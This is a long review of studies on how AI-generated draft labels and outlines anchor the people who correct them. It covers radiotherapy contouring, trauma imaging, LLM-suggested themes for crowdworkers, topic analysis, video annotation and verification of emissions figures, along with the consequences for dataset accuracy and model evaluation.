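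In *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy*, Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) tested whether the quality of the draft affects the corrected outline. They searched 213 treatment sessions from nine patients with bladder cancer for places where two algorithms put the boundary of the bladder target more than 5 mm apart, and selected 13 such segments. All lay near landmarks such as the pubic bone, so the researchers could line up two scans from the same session and copy the approved outline from the first scan to the second to serve as the reference.

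The design largely avoids the problem of defining the right boundary, because the physicians saw the approved outline on the first scan and only had to reproduce it on the second, where the bladder had changed shape.

Thirteen physicians corrected drafts from both algorithms and a draft that copied the old outline across. They worked in three sessions within three months, with up to 100 minutes for ten outlines. The order was random, and nobody knew which algorithm had produced a draft.

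Each of the 13 physicians corrected both algorithms' drafts for 13 segments, which gives 169 pairs. In 151 of them (89.4%), the outline that began further from the reference also ended further from it. If the physicians had fully corrected for the drafts, this should have happened about half the time. The 95% confidence interval is 83.7% to 93.6%, but it is probably too narrow because it treats the pairs as independent.

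The physicians made the larger change to the worse draft in 119 of the 169 pairs, but the change was usually too small. On average, 70% of a draft's error remained after correction. At that rate, a 10 mm error shrinks to 7 mm and a 3 mm error to 2.1 mm, so the worse draft is still much worse even though the physician moved its boundary more than three times as far.

Individual physicians left between 43% and about all of the error. Those with less than two years of outlining experience left 12 to 13 percentage points more than their colleagues, but those with over four years did no better than those with two to four.

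After Guberina and colleagues used a statistical method to merge all the physicians' corrected outlines of each segment into a consensus, about 62% of the draft's error remained, which was not significantly better than the result for individual physicians. Merging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all started from the same misplaced boundary. A dataset project that averages several experts' corrections of one draft faces the same problem.

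The researchers chose segments where the algorithms disagreed strongly, so the figures might not apply to ordinary stretches of boundary. They therefore also examined the rest of each outline, where the two drafts were typically only 1.83 mm apart. About 75% of that difference remained after correction. These parts had no reference, but two corrected outlines of the same bladder should have converged.

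To find out whether the remaining errors mattered for treatment, the researchers calculated the dose to the tissue that the outlines had missed. Radiotherapy plans add a safety margin around the target, which adaptive treatment is meant to shrink. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the areas missed by the generally worse algorithm (five of 13) would have received an effective dose below 95% of the prescription. After correction, the figure was 23% (three) with the same margin, 15% (two) with 5 mm and 8% (one) with 7 mm. These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 13 segments. The missed areas were also small, with a median of 1.4% of the target's volume.

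This is strong evidence of anchoring, because the same physicians outlined the same anatomy differently depending on the draft they started from. Guberina and colleagues call this automation bias, but every physician started from a draft, so the experiment does not show that they would have done better without one. The experiment was also limited to one hospital, and a dataset project may be able to give its annotators more than the ten minutes per outline allowed here.

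### Higher agreement and lower accuracy

Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI-assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, did include work from scratch. Two oncologists, each with over ten years of experience, outlined the prostate target and nearby organs on the scans of 15 patients. Two months later they corrected a commercial program's drafts for the same patients. The researchers measured how well the two agreed and then, with ten more patients, how closely each set of outlines matched a consensus by three experts. The mean Dice coefficients were as follows, with the two oncologists' results separated by a slash:

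| | Agreement, from scratch | Agreement, with the draft | Draft against consensus | Corrected against consensus | From scratch against consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate target | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.83 |
| Rectum | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.86 |
| Bladder | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.93 / 0.91 |
| Right femoral head | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.94 |

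With the draft, the oncologists agreed more with each other on every structure, but their outlines of the target were significantly further from the consensus. For the rectum, one oncologist did worse with the draft, and the other had the same Dice coefficient with or without it. For the bladder and the femoral heads (the tops of the thigh bones), which have clearer edges, the corrected outlines were about as good as those drawn from scratch, or slightly better.

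For the target, the corrected outlines overlapped with the consensus more than the draft did, but less than the oncologists' unaided work. The draft was 0.26 short of perfect overlap and the corrected outlines were 0.19 and 0.20 short, so about three quarters of the shortfall remained. This is close to the 70% in the bladder experiment, although the two experiments used different measures (Dice and distance). For the bladder, the draft was already as good as the oncologists' own work, so staying close to it did no harm.

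Overlap scores can also miss local errors. Arjmandi and colleagues measured the largest boundary error after excluding the worst 5% of the boundary. For the second oncologist's target outlines, this was 5.4 mm when drawn from scratch and 11.8 mm when edited from the draft, compared with 9.7 mm for the unedited draft. This oncologist's edits improved the overlap but made the outline less accurate in places.

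The result fits the definition of automation bias, since both oncologists had drawn better target outlines unaided. Arjmandi and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may instead have seen the remaining errors and judged the outlines good enough for treatment. The study does not show which explanation is correct. The loss of accuracy is the same either way for someone using the outlines as reference labels, but the remedy differs. Clearer instructions about the required precision would help annotators who knowingly leave errors more than those who don't notice them. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the study included only two oncologists and one program.

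The study's dose calculations show why a treatment plan is a poor test of an outline. The researchers took plans designed for the consensus outlines and calculated how much radiation the other outlines would receive. The oncologists' own outlines were closer to the consensus than the corrected ones but often received less radiation, because the corrected outlines were too small in the middle of the prostate and so fitted more easily inside the planned dose. When the researchers made a new plan for each outline, all the plans met the clinic's limits, but a plan can meet those limits even if the outline leaves out part of the prostate.

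### Agreement across 25 studies

Few studies of outline correction would have detected this loss of accuracy. *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software* (Darby, Kilgour and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that, in nearly all of them, annotators agreed more with each other when they started from drafts. Only the study by Arjmandi and colleagues explicitly assessed automation bias. The studies' measures differed too much for the reviewers to combine the results into one estimate.

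Improvements were most consistent for structures with clear edges, such as the lungs, bladder and heart, where agreement with a draft was typically 0.97 or higher. Drafts made little difference for lymph-node regions in some studies of the breast and pelvis. No study found that drafts eliminated disagreement.

Some of the largest increases, however, were for structures that are difficult to see. In a study by Pang and colleagues (2025), mean Dice for the left brachial plexus, a bundle of nerves in the neck and shoulder, was 0.33 when doctors worked from scratch and 0.89 when they started with a draft. A draft does not make the nerves more visible, so much of this rise probably came from doctors keeping the same proposed boundary, whether or not it was correct. But the draft may also have led them to apply a convention more consistently, which would be useful if that convention followed the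 agreed guideline.

Darby and colleagues caution that greater consistency does not guarantee greater accuracy. They also note that several studies left only one to four weeks between sessions on the same scans, so people may have repeated outlines they remembered.

### Drafts that improved accuracy

The largest experiment supports using drafts. Rasmussen, Akbarov and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of E-Learning Interventions and Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Contouring Skills in Radiotherapy*, enrolled 97 oncologists at 23 institutions in low- and middle-income countries. They randomly assigned each institution either to outline eight head-and-neck organs from scratch or to correct drafts. Three experts had separately outlined the same organs without seeing the drafts, and the researchers combined these outlines into a reference.

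Before any teaching, median Dice was higher with the draft for five of the eight organs: the oral cavity (by 0.10), parotid gland (0.07), optic nerve (0.05), spinal cord (0.04) and jawbone (0.02). The experts never saw the drafts, so errors in the drafts could not have affected the reference.

The participants still left some errors in place. Across all rounds with drafts, they accepted 335 outlines, or 24%, without editing them. Only 100 of these were closer to the reference than the average for the same patient and study group. Editing would probably have improved most of the others, since colleagues who started from the same draft came closer to the reference on average.

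These results are compatible with those from the prostate study. If a draft is better than what an annotator would draw alone, correcting it only partway toward the annotator's own judgement still gives a better outline than working without it. The drafts in the larger experiment followed published guidelines, and only 27 of the 94 oncologists who described their background named head and neck cancer among their specialties. The two oncologists in the prostate study were experienced and drew the target better than the program did.

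Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning-based automatic contouring*, found both greater influence and better accuracy at one hospital. They ran the hospital's program on the scans of 50 rectal cancer patients treated before the program existed. The program's organ outlines had a mean Dice score, a measure of overlap, of 0.80 against the doctors' final outlines. Among 50 later patients, whose doctors had started from the program's drafts, the mean was 0.88. The score for the target did not rise significantly (0.87 to 0.88). The two groups were different patients but similar in age, sex and stage of disease, so the drafts probably moved the doctors' organ outlines closer to the program's.

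In a separate experiment, six oncologists outlined 21 patients' scans, either from scratch or with drafts from this program or a newer one. Nobody outlined the same patient twice, so memory could not affect the comparison. For the target, mean Dice against the reference was 0.91 from scratch, 0.93 with the older program's drafts and 0.94 with the newer program's. For the organs, it was 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92. The difference between the two programs was significant for the bladder and femoral heads but not for the target. The reference came from the hospital's clinical review, and both programs had been trained on the hospital's data, so local habits may have made the drafts look more accurate than they would elsewhere.

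### Blinded judgements of corrected outlines

Another way to test for bias is to ask experts whether the finished outlines are acceptable without telling them how anyone made them. Casati and colleagues did this with four oncologists and six patients. Each oncologist reviewed outlines of the bladder, rectum, lymph nodes and femoral heads, including some that they had drawn from scratch and some that they had made from a draft. The researchers mixed in other people's work to make the oncologists' own harder to recognise. This gave 96 structures for which the same person had judged both of their own versions:

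| | From-scratch outline accepted | From-scratch outline rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected outline accepted | 81 | 8 |
| Corrected outline rejected | 4 | 3 |

The oncologists accepted 89 corrected outlines and 85 from-scratch ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.39). Only the 12 structures whose two outlines received different verdicts help show which method was better. By the usual calculation, the data are compatible with an acceptance rate for corrected outlines anywhere from 3 points lower to 11 points higher than for from-scratch ones. Casati and colleagues acknowledge that there could be a bias that a sample of this size would not reveal.

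The test makes a large increase in unacceptable outlines unlikely. It is less informative about shifts of a few millimetres, because an outline can be acceptable without being exact. The judges had also made the corrections themselves, so they could easily overlook an error they had already missed while editing. The drafts they corrected were good, with a mean Dice score of 0.96 for the femoral heads and 0.83 for the rectum.

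Dreizin, Zhang and colleagues used an independent judge in *Accelerating voxelwise annotation of cross-sectional imaging through AI collaborative labeling* (2023). They were building datasets of internal bleeding on CT scans of injured patients. The blood collects in irregular pools and is hard to label consistently. In an earlier study of abdominal bleeding, two rounds of labels by the same annotator had a mean Dice of only 0.70.

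An expert labelled 57 scans from scratch and also corrected drafts of the same scans. A radiologist with 15 years of trauma experience then graded the labels on a nine-point scale without knowing their source. The corrected drafts averaged 8.4 and the labels made from scratch averaged 7.8, a significant difference. Most of the advantage came from bleeding in the abdomen, where the averages were 8.3 and 7.4. The differences for the chest and pelvis were smaller and not significant.

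The unedited drafts also averaged 7.8. Dreizin and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many scans can average out occasional human errors, and they show cases where a model labelled blood that the expert had missed. This gives an annotator a good reason to change little in a draft. The independent radiologist could not reliably recognise the machine's work and misidentified the source in 12 of 18 cases.

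This study had one annotator and one judge, and the researchers chose its size only to detect differences in time. Dreizin and colleagues recommend using corrected drafts as reference labels only if they take less time than human labels, receive higher blinded grades, and start from drafts that an expert struggles to distinguish from human work. Corrected drafts with errors of a few millimetres, like those in the bladder experiment, could meet all three conditions if the errors looked plausible to the judge.

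### Time saved on organs, tumours and bleeding

Editing an outline is usually much quicker than drawing one. The table gives mean times per patient, except for bleeding, where the times are medians:

| | From scratch | With a draft | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs and lymph nodes in the pelvis (Casati and colleagues) | 35.5 min | 19.5 min | 45% |
| Rectal cancer, older program (Wang and colleagues) | 41.2 min | 21.7 min | 47% |
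| Rectal cancer, newer program (Wang and colleagues) | 41.2 min | 17.0 min | 59% |
| Internal bleeding (Dreizin and colleagues) | 602 s | 69 s | 89% |

Starting from a draft made labelling bleeding 8.7 times faster, which is an exceptional saving. From scratch, the expert had to fill in every part of a pool of blood, so larger pools took longer. With a draft, most of the pool was already filled in, and editing time depended only weakly on its volume. The researchers also had 460 labelled scans from earlier studies to train their models on. A project that had to label that many itself, at the expert's average speed, would need to process about 520 more scans before the drafts saved as much time as the training labels had taken.

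How much time doctors save by editing a draft outline instead of drawing one from scratch depends on what they are outlining. In Casati and colleagues' study, the saving ranged from 32% for the rectum, whose lower limit is hard to see, to 74% for the femoral heads. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* (2025) reports a survey at one clinic in which staff saved an average of 51% of their time on organs and a negligible amount on targets. But drafts can save time on targets if they are good enough. In Wang and colleagues' study, oncologists needed 22.9 minutes to draw the target from scratch, 11.3 to edit the older program's draft and 8.3 to edit the newer one's.

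Studies also differ in how they measure time. Rasmussen and colleagues found that drafts saved 6.6 minutes on the jawbone, but they counted only the time an oncologist held down the mouse button to draw or edit, not the time spent looking at the scan and judging the draft.

### Unedited drafts in routine practice

Experiments last a few sessions, while annotators on a large project may correct drafts from the same program for months. *Auditing the clinical usage of deep-learning based organ-at-risk auto-segmentation* (Mason, Doherty and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,255 radiotherapy patients at a hospital over 18 months. The share of organ outlines that staff left unedited rose from 21.5% to 40%. Part of the rise came from changes to the software and local guidelines, but excluding the three affected organs, the share still rose from 24.5% to between 40% and 47%.

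For the remaining organs, the average overlap between drafts and final outlines hardly changed. The overlap measure ignored differences of up to 3 mm, so staff may mainly have stopped making small edits. Staff told the researchers that they had started following guidelines more closely, as the program did, and no longer corrected parts of an organ that would not affect treatment. Mason and colleagues think that automation bias and deliberate choice probably both contributed.

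Skipping these edits can be sensible in a clinic but can still cause problems in a dataset. If staff correct the outline of the spinal canal only near the tumour, the rest remains machine-generated. Someone who later used the outline as a reference label could not tell which parts a person had checked.

Drafts are also less reliable for unusual patients. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software* (Tozuka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) tested unedited drafts for 69 patients, some with pacemakers, collapsed lungs or artificial hips. Mean Dice in the chest was 0.856 for typical patients and 0.808 for unusual ones. In the pelvis it was 0.874 for typical patients and 0.754 for those with artificial hips. If annotators correct a similar share of the error in every draft, the finished outlines will be least accurate for the unusual patients.

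One unedited rectum outline in that study made the highest dose to the organ appear 4.25 Gy lower than it was, hiding a breach of the clinic's limit. A low Dice coefficient does not reliably identify such cases. The four reviewers judged every draft prostate outline usable, either as drawn or after revision, although only 41% of them had a Dice coefficient above 0.8.

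## Labelling tasks with no single right answer

The edge of a lymph-node region is partly a matter of convention, but a project can agree on a convention and measure outlines against it. This doesn't work for some tasks, such as judging how worried a comment's author is. Competent readers may differ, and a longer guideline would only impose one of their answers on the rest. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) calls plausible variation in annotation "human label variation" and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all hold. Because more than one label can be plausible, *MAFALDA* (2023), a benchmark for detecting fallacies, allows several alternative labels for the same passage.

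### Why counting accepted errors no longer works

If a draft label is one of several defensible ones, an annotator who keeps or replaces it is neither undercorrecting nor overcorrecting, but the draft can still change the finished dataset.

Suppose 100 people rate how concerned the author of a comment is about rents. From scratch, 60 would choose "moderately" and 40 "very", and both are reasonable. The draft proposes "very", and a third of the 60 adopt it:

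| | From scratch | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately concerned | 60 | 40 |
| Very concerned | 40 | 60 |
| Defensible labels | 100% | 100% |
| Chance that two people agree | 52% | 52% |

A dataset that keeps only the majority label now records the opposite answer, even though the annotators have made no mistakes and agree as often as before.

For these tasks, the relevant effect is the shift in the distribution of labels. A simple measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in each label's share, which is 20 percentage points in this example. Drafts can shift the distribution most when they propose labels that few people would have chosen from scratch. Measuring the shift requires a control group that labels the same items from scratch, and the shift is evidence of an effect only if it is larger than the difference expected by chance between two groups of people.

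### Crowdworkers and a language model's themes

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, by Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara, included such a control group. In the study, 410 crowdworkers made more than 7,000 annotations. They mainly labelled 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about community resources and vaccine decisions during the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "Getting back to normal", and annotators could give a quote any number of them or none. Five people labelled each quote in each condition, and nobody took part in more than one condition.

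The control group saw only the quotes. The other groups also saw themes suggested by the language model GPT-4, either as a list under the quote, as the same list with a note that it came from an AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

Annotators took longer with suggestions. The control group averaged 54 seconds per quote, compared with 78 for the plain list, 79 for the list with the note and 66 for the highlighted answers. Annotators with suggestions also had to rate how helpful they were, which may explain some of the extra time. In a partial replication with 200 quotes from Boston, annotators took 84 seconds with suggestions and 72 without.

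The suggestions had a large effect on the labels. The table shows what share of the model's suggested themes the annotators applied. The control group saw no suggestions, so its figures show how often people chose GPT-4's themes unprompted. The last column is for another group, which saw suggestions from Llama 3.1.

| Suggested themes applied by | From scratch | With GPT-4's suggestions | With Llama's suggestions |
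|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five people | 40% | 81–87% | 65% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% | 53% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% | 30% |

Majority voting can magnify a smaller effect on individuals. If five people each have an independent 45% chance of applying a theme, a majority applies it about 41% of the time. If that chance rises to 70%, a majority applies it about 84% of the time, so an increase of 25 points in individual acceptance would be enough to double the overlap. Real suggestions differ in how plausible they are, so this calculation does not reproduce the figures for four or five people.

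Annotators with suggestions generally felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple check questions about as often as the control group, so they were probably still reading. But Schroeder and colleagues had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone agreed in a preliminary test, so the results are weak evidence of how carefully people judged the doubtful cases.

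The change was large enough that a researcher studying why people got vaccinated would have drawn a different conclusion from each set of labels. In the control group, a majority of annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, a quarter as many as "Getting back to normal". With the plain list of suggestions, a majority found it in 19 quotes, and the two themes were equally common.

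### How the model's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79

Researchers often use human labels to grade a model, so Schroeder and colleagues tested what happens when the model has influenced those labels. They used the F1 score, which for a single theme is

F1 = 2 × (quotes both labelled) / (quotes the crowd labelled + quotes the model labelled)

Averaged over the 20 themes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. The models' own answers had not changed, so neither model had become any better at the task. (Parsers' scores can be inflated for the same reason.)

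For "Basing decisions on data", GPT-4's score rose from 0.36 against the control group's labels to 0.81 against the labels the crowd chose with suggestions. The control group applied the theme to 4 quotes and the crowd with suggestions applied it to 19, so the scores imply that GPT-4 had suggested it for 18. Those 18 included all 4 of the control group's quotes, which gives 2 × 4 / (4 + 18), or 0.36. They also included 15 of the 19 quotes from the crowd with suggestions, which gives 2 × 15 / (19 + 18), or 0.81. GPT-4 had suggested the theme for 14 quotes where the unaided majority did not apply it, and the crowd with suggestions applied it to at least 11 of them.

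The new labels cannot serve as an independent test of the model, although the higher score does not prove that they are worse. GPT-4's labels also matched Llama's (0.62) better than either model's labels matched the control group's. The two models may therefore interpret the themes in the same way as each other but differently from the crowd. Schroeder and colleagues suggest this for "Health Education & Support", on which GPT-4 initially scored only 0.20. If they are right, annotators who followed the suggestions were labelling a slightly different concept under the same name.

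### Analysts who drew up their own topics

In the New York experiment, the list of themes was fixed in advance, but in many research projects analysts first read documents and decide which topics to label. Choi and colleagues (2024) studied this step with experts analysing AI policy in India. Experts who saw a model's list of topics drew up a different list from those who did not. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, report that the model's suggestions in that study made the work significantly faster but also anchored the experts.

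Akter and colleagues adapted the experiment for school improvement plans, which school principals in Missouri write each year. Six analysts read 11 plans on their own, and those in the same condition then met in pairs to agree on a list of topics:

| | Topics in the pair's list | Of these, also in the model's list of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 15 | 4 |
| With the model's list | 8 | 3 |
| With the list and a warning about anchoring | 11 | 7 |

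Both pairs who saw the model's list found fewer topics than the unaided pair, and the researchers describe those topics as broader and more generic. Seeing the list did not consistently increase overlap with the model, since the pair who saw it without a warning shared fewer topics with the model than the unaided pair did. Each condition had only one pair, so the lists might also differ because some people prefer broad categories. When all six analysts met to agree on a final list of 13 topics, they included five that the model had missed altogether, among them attendance and classroom environment.

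The second stage gives better evidence because every analyst worked in all three conditions. They assigned the 13 topics to passages from 12 other plans. They agreed with the model 55% of the time when they worked from scratch and 73% when they saw its suggestions, and kappa between analysts rose from 0.57 to 0.71. The warning made little difference (71% and 0.69). All the analysts worked from scratch first, so practice may have made them more consistent with one another, but there is no obvious reason it would have brought them closer to the model.

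The model also scored higher here when it was judged by labels made with its suggestions, so inflated scores can occur with analysts as well as anonymous crowdworkers. Against the unaided labels, 68% of the topics the model assigned were right, and it found 55% of the topics the analysts had assigned. Against the labels made with its suggestions, the figures were 84% and 69%.

### Comments about housing

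Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?*, looked for the same effect in social media comments about the housing market. Annotators recorded how concerned each commenter was, which factors affected housing affordability, and what the commenter thought made the situation better or worse. They labelled one dataset from scratch, then corrected a language model's draft labels for another.

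Agreement was much higher in the second round. The distribution of labels changed significantly, and so did the combinations in which they appeared. The second change matters when studying, for example, whether the most worried authors blame different causes from the others. The researchers conclude that the drafts made the annotations converge and eroded human subjectivity.

Francis and colleagues found no similar shift in the language model's own labels, which is good evidence that the convergence was not caused by a difference between the two sets of comments. Practice is harder to rule out, because everyone labelled from scratch first and annotators may settle on a shared interpretation as they gain experience. In Schulz and colleagues' study of diagnostic reasoning, agreement on the teaching texts initially rose even among experts who had no suggestions. A group that labelled both sets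 of comments from scratch would have shown how much of the convergence was due to the drafts.

### Surveillance video

A draft can make annotators more consistent in one part of a task and leave the rest mostly unchanged. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) tested this in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, using surveillance-style video in which it is often unclear when an event starts or ends and whether it is abnormal. Eighteen volunteers each labelled five videos from scratch and five with a draft. The researchers balanced the order of the two conditions, and no volunteer saw the same video twice.

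The researchers compared two people's divisions of a video using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 when the divisions are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance. They also calculated entropy, a measure of variety that is 0 when everyone gives the same label and rises as labels are spread more evenly.

| | From scratch | With the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per video | 190 s | 146 s |
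| Agreement between annotators (AMI) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Match with the human consensus (AMI) | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in the number of segments | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Entropy of event labels | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Entropy of "normal" and "abnormal" | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The draft saved annotators 23% of their time and made them more consistent about when events began and ended. They varied more in how many segments they divided a video into, and the variety of their labels hardly changed. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the draft mainly standardised the timing and did not cause a large shift away from the human consensus. They add that this does not prove that all meaningful disagreement survived.

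Two of the measures are weaker evidence than they may seem. The consensus for each video combined all six people's annotations, and on average three of them had used the draft. If the draft pulled these three towards its own labels, it pulled the consensus in the same direction. A consensus of only the unaided annotations would have been a stricter standard. Entropy, the other measure, does not depend on which label is more common, so in the rent example it is the same before and after the draft reverses the majority. Comparing how often people chose "abnormal" with and without the draft would be more informative.

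The edits are more reassuring. Annotators relabelled half of the draft's segments and left only 24% unchanged. In 32% of cases, they reversed the model's judgement of whether an event was normal. But they never deleted a segment, so they may still have built their answers around events the model picked out.

### Two readings of convergence

One reading is that drafts remove noise. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that hides an item's true label, and lists lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and mistakes among its causes. Attention could easily lapse in the New York experiment, where annotators had to keep 20 themes in mind for every quote. If each person overlooks a theme 60% of the time when it applies, a majority of five will find it in only about a third of the quotes where it belongs. A suggestion could remind annotators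 of a theme they would have accepted if they had thought of it. On this reading, the 15 additional quotes about basing decisions on data may be ones that the control group missed.

The other reading is that drafts erase real differences of view. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, argues that disagreement often carries information about people's experience, and that asking humans to verify a model's labels introduces anchoring and removes their voices. One study in the review, by Patton and colleagues, compared how students and community members labelled posts by vulnerable people in Chicago. The students consistently saw less aggression, while the community members flagged more posts because they wanted to protect their neighbours. A draft that followed the students' interpretation might bring the two groups' labels closer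 together, but the dataset would lose what the community members knew.

There is also evidence that people who disagree are often not confused. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) covers a task in which annotators decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one answer when unsure, but gave a single answer 83% of the time. Much of the variation therefore came from people who had clear but different judgements. However, a confident judgement can still be wrong, and a careless annotator may also give a single answer.

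The same dataset can contain some disagreement that is noise and some that isn't. In the video study, a half-second difference over when a fight began is probably noise, but a difference over whether the fight was abnormal may not be. A single agreement score that combines the two doesn't show which kind of disagreement the draft annotations have reduced.

### Evidence that would tell them apart

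The direction of a shift is a first clue to whether a draft only removed noise. Annotators who choose labels at random flatten the distribution but do not change which label is most common among the other annotators, so removing their noise should strengthen the existing majority. A draft that turns a minority answer into the majority answer, as in the rent example, must have had some other effect. The direction is less useful for themes that annotators can overlook, because oversights make a theme less frequent and a good reminder would make it more frequent.

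Repeated labelling provides a more direct test. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, recommend measuring intra-annotator agreement, which is how often the same person gives the same label on a second occasion. Suppose two people agree with each other on 60% of comments. If each also repeats their own earlier label only 60% of the time, noise could explain all their disagreements. If each repeats their own label 95% of the time, they hold stable and different views. A draft that then raised their agreement to 80% would have overridden some of those views. Annotators should complete both rounds before seeing the draft, with enough time between rounds to forget their answers.

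Annotators can also judge their own labels. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four people labelled pairs of statements and explained each label, then judged in a second round whether the explanations were valid. A label counted as an error if the person who gave it rejected every explanation they had written for it. A project could apply the same test to labels that people gave from scratch but that disappeared when annotators saw a draft. The draft has probably removed mistakes if the annotators reject those labels, and opinions if they stand by them.

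Another option is to give different groups different drafts of the same items, each proposing a defensible label. The groups should end up with similar labels if drafts only help people notice what they would have accepted anyway, but each group should move towards its own drafts if drafts anchor people. Schroeder and colleagues had suitable groups for this test, since some annotators saw GPT-4's suggestions and others saw Llama's. Each model scored 0.79 against the labels it had influenced, which fits either explanation. Each model's score against the labels the other had influenced would be more informative.

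It also matters whose labels disappear. Carelessness should be spread fairly evenly over people of different backgrounds, so a loss concentrated in one group, such as community members, would suggest that the draft was suppressing a shared view. For the New York quotes, one could also check whether the suggestions moved the crowd's labels closer to those of the community workers who wrote the list of themes and had labelled quotes from the same conversations. The workers' labels show what they meant by the themes, though other labels are defensible too.

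### Whether crowdworkers are easier to sway

Crowdworkers have particular reasons to follow a suggestion. They usually have no connection with the people whose words they are labelling, and Munir and colleagues describe how platforms can refuse to pay them if they depart from what the requester wants. A worker who thinks the suggestion is the expected answer may accept it to be safe. The same pressure can affect people who label from scratch, so even a control group's labels may vary less than the workers' honest opinions.

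Experts may resist a model's suggestions more than other annotators do. In the study by Schulz and colleagues, the experts' annotations shifted only modestly towards the model's. *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026) describes three researchers who at first welcomed an AI's structure for their data but kept their own codes wherever the two conflicted. One deleted AI codes that had lost the meaning of the context. However, that paper has no comparison with unaided work, and the clinicians who marked fewer medical terms when given a draft had not noticed the change.

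The analysts of school plans were clearly influenced, even though they knew the field and, in one condition, had been explicitly warned. Their agreement with the model rose by 19 points, while the New York crowd's overlap with the model rose by more than 40. These figures are not directly comparable, because the tasks were different and the second figure counts majority decisions, which magnify individual changes. To measure how much expertise protects against a draft's influence, researchers would have to give experts and crowdworkers the same drafts of the same items.

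## Who does the correcting and how the screen asks for it

Annotators differ in more than expertise. Some distrust AI before they see the first draft label, and some work on screens where rejecting a label takes longer than accepting it. Beck and colleagues ran a preregistered experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers to test whether these differences affect how well people correct draft labels.

### Four principles from survey research

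Beck and colleagues based their hypotheses on the principles of dependent verification, which Lyberg and colleagues set out in 2012 for people who check survey codes.

Because people try to save mental effort, annotators may learn to favour accepting a label if rejecting it leads to a further question. Survey respondents do the same when one answer brings more questions than another. First impressions can also serve as a shortcut, so the first few labels may determine what an annotator thinks of the system. Liking or trusting a source can override an annotator's judgement about the item on the screen. People also expect a system's output to follow some logic, so they do not watch for random mistakes.

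The experiment tested the first three ideas. Beck and colleagues could not observe what patterns annotators expected, so they left the last one untested. They also tested whether bonus pay would discourage shortcuts.

### The experiment with ten emissions tables

Participants were US residents on Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. Each saw ten tables from company reports, with a figure for one year and one category of emissions that supposedly came from an AI. The same three tables always came first. The other seven followed in random order, four with a wrong figure and three with a right one, and only these seven counted towards the results. The researchers randomly varied three things:

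| | Conditions | Result on the seven scored figures |
|---|---|---|
| After rejecting a figure | Enter the right value, or just reject | Fewer rejections when a value was required |
| First three figures | All right, or all wrong | No clear difference |
| Bonus | £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, or none | No clear difference |

Requiring people to enter a value reduced their engagement and led them to accept more wrong figures, which are the findings emphasized in the abstract. But they also rejected fewer right figures and were slightly more accurate (68% against 66%, p = 0.028). In regression models that adjusted for age, attitudes, time spent and other factors, they still made fewer corrections and spoiled fewer right figures, but accuracy was the same in both groups. The extra work made people more reluctant to reject figures without making them less accurate.

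Whether that reluctance does harm depends on the draft. Here four of the seven figures were wrong, so accepting them too readily hurt accuracy. In a draft that is 90% right, lowering the overcorrection rate by one point adds 0.9 points of accuracy, while raising the undercorrection rate by one point subtracts only 0.1.

Rejecting a figure without correcting it also leaves the project without a finished label. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the figures and another could correct the rejected ones, so that judges do the same work whatever they decide. They did not test this, and the second group would have to read every rejected item again. There is some evidence that dividing a task changes the labels. In his dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) reports that annotators labelled hate speech differently when the questions were split across two screens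 than when they appeared on one. That result does not show which layout gives better labels.

The early errors may have had no effect because people judged each table on its own, or because they already had firm opinions about AI. Three figures may also be too few to change anyone's mind. The breast X-ray experiment that found strong effects began with ten correct suggestions.

The bonus was a weak incentive. Only one person in ten would receive it, so it was worth an average of 7.5p, on top of £1.95 for the task. Beck and colleagues also think that many participants were already doing their best.

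### Wrong digits and broken rules

Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke a labelling rule, although the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Anyone can find a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but an annotator can find a broken rule only by understanding what the number in the table means, for example whether it covers the whole company.

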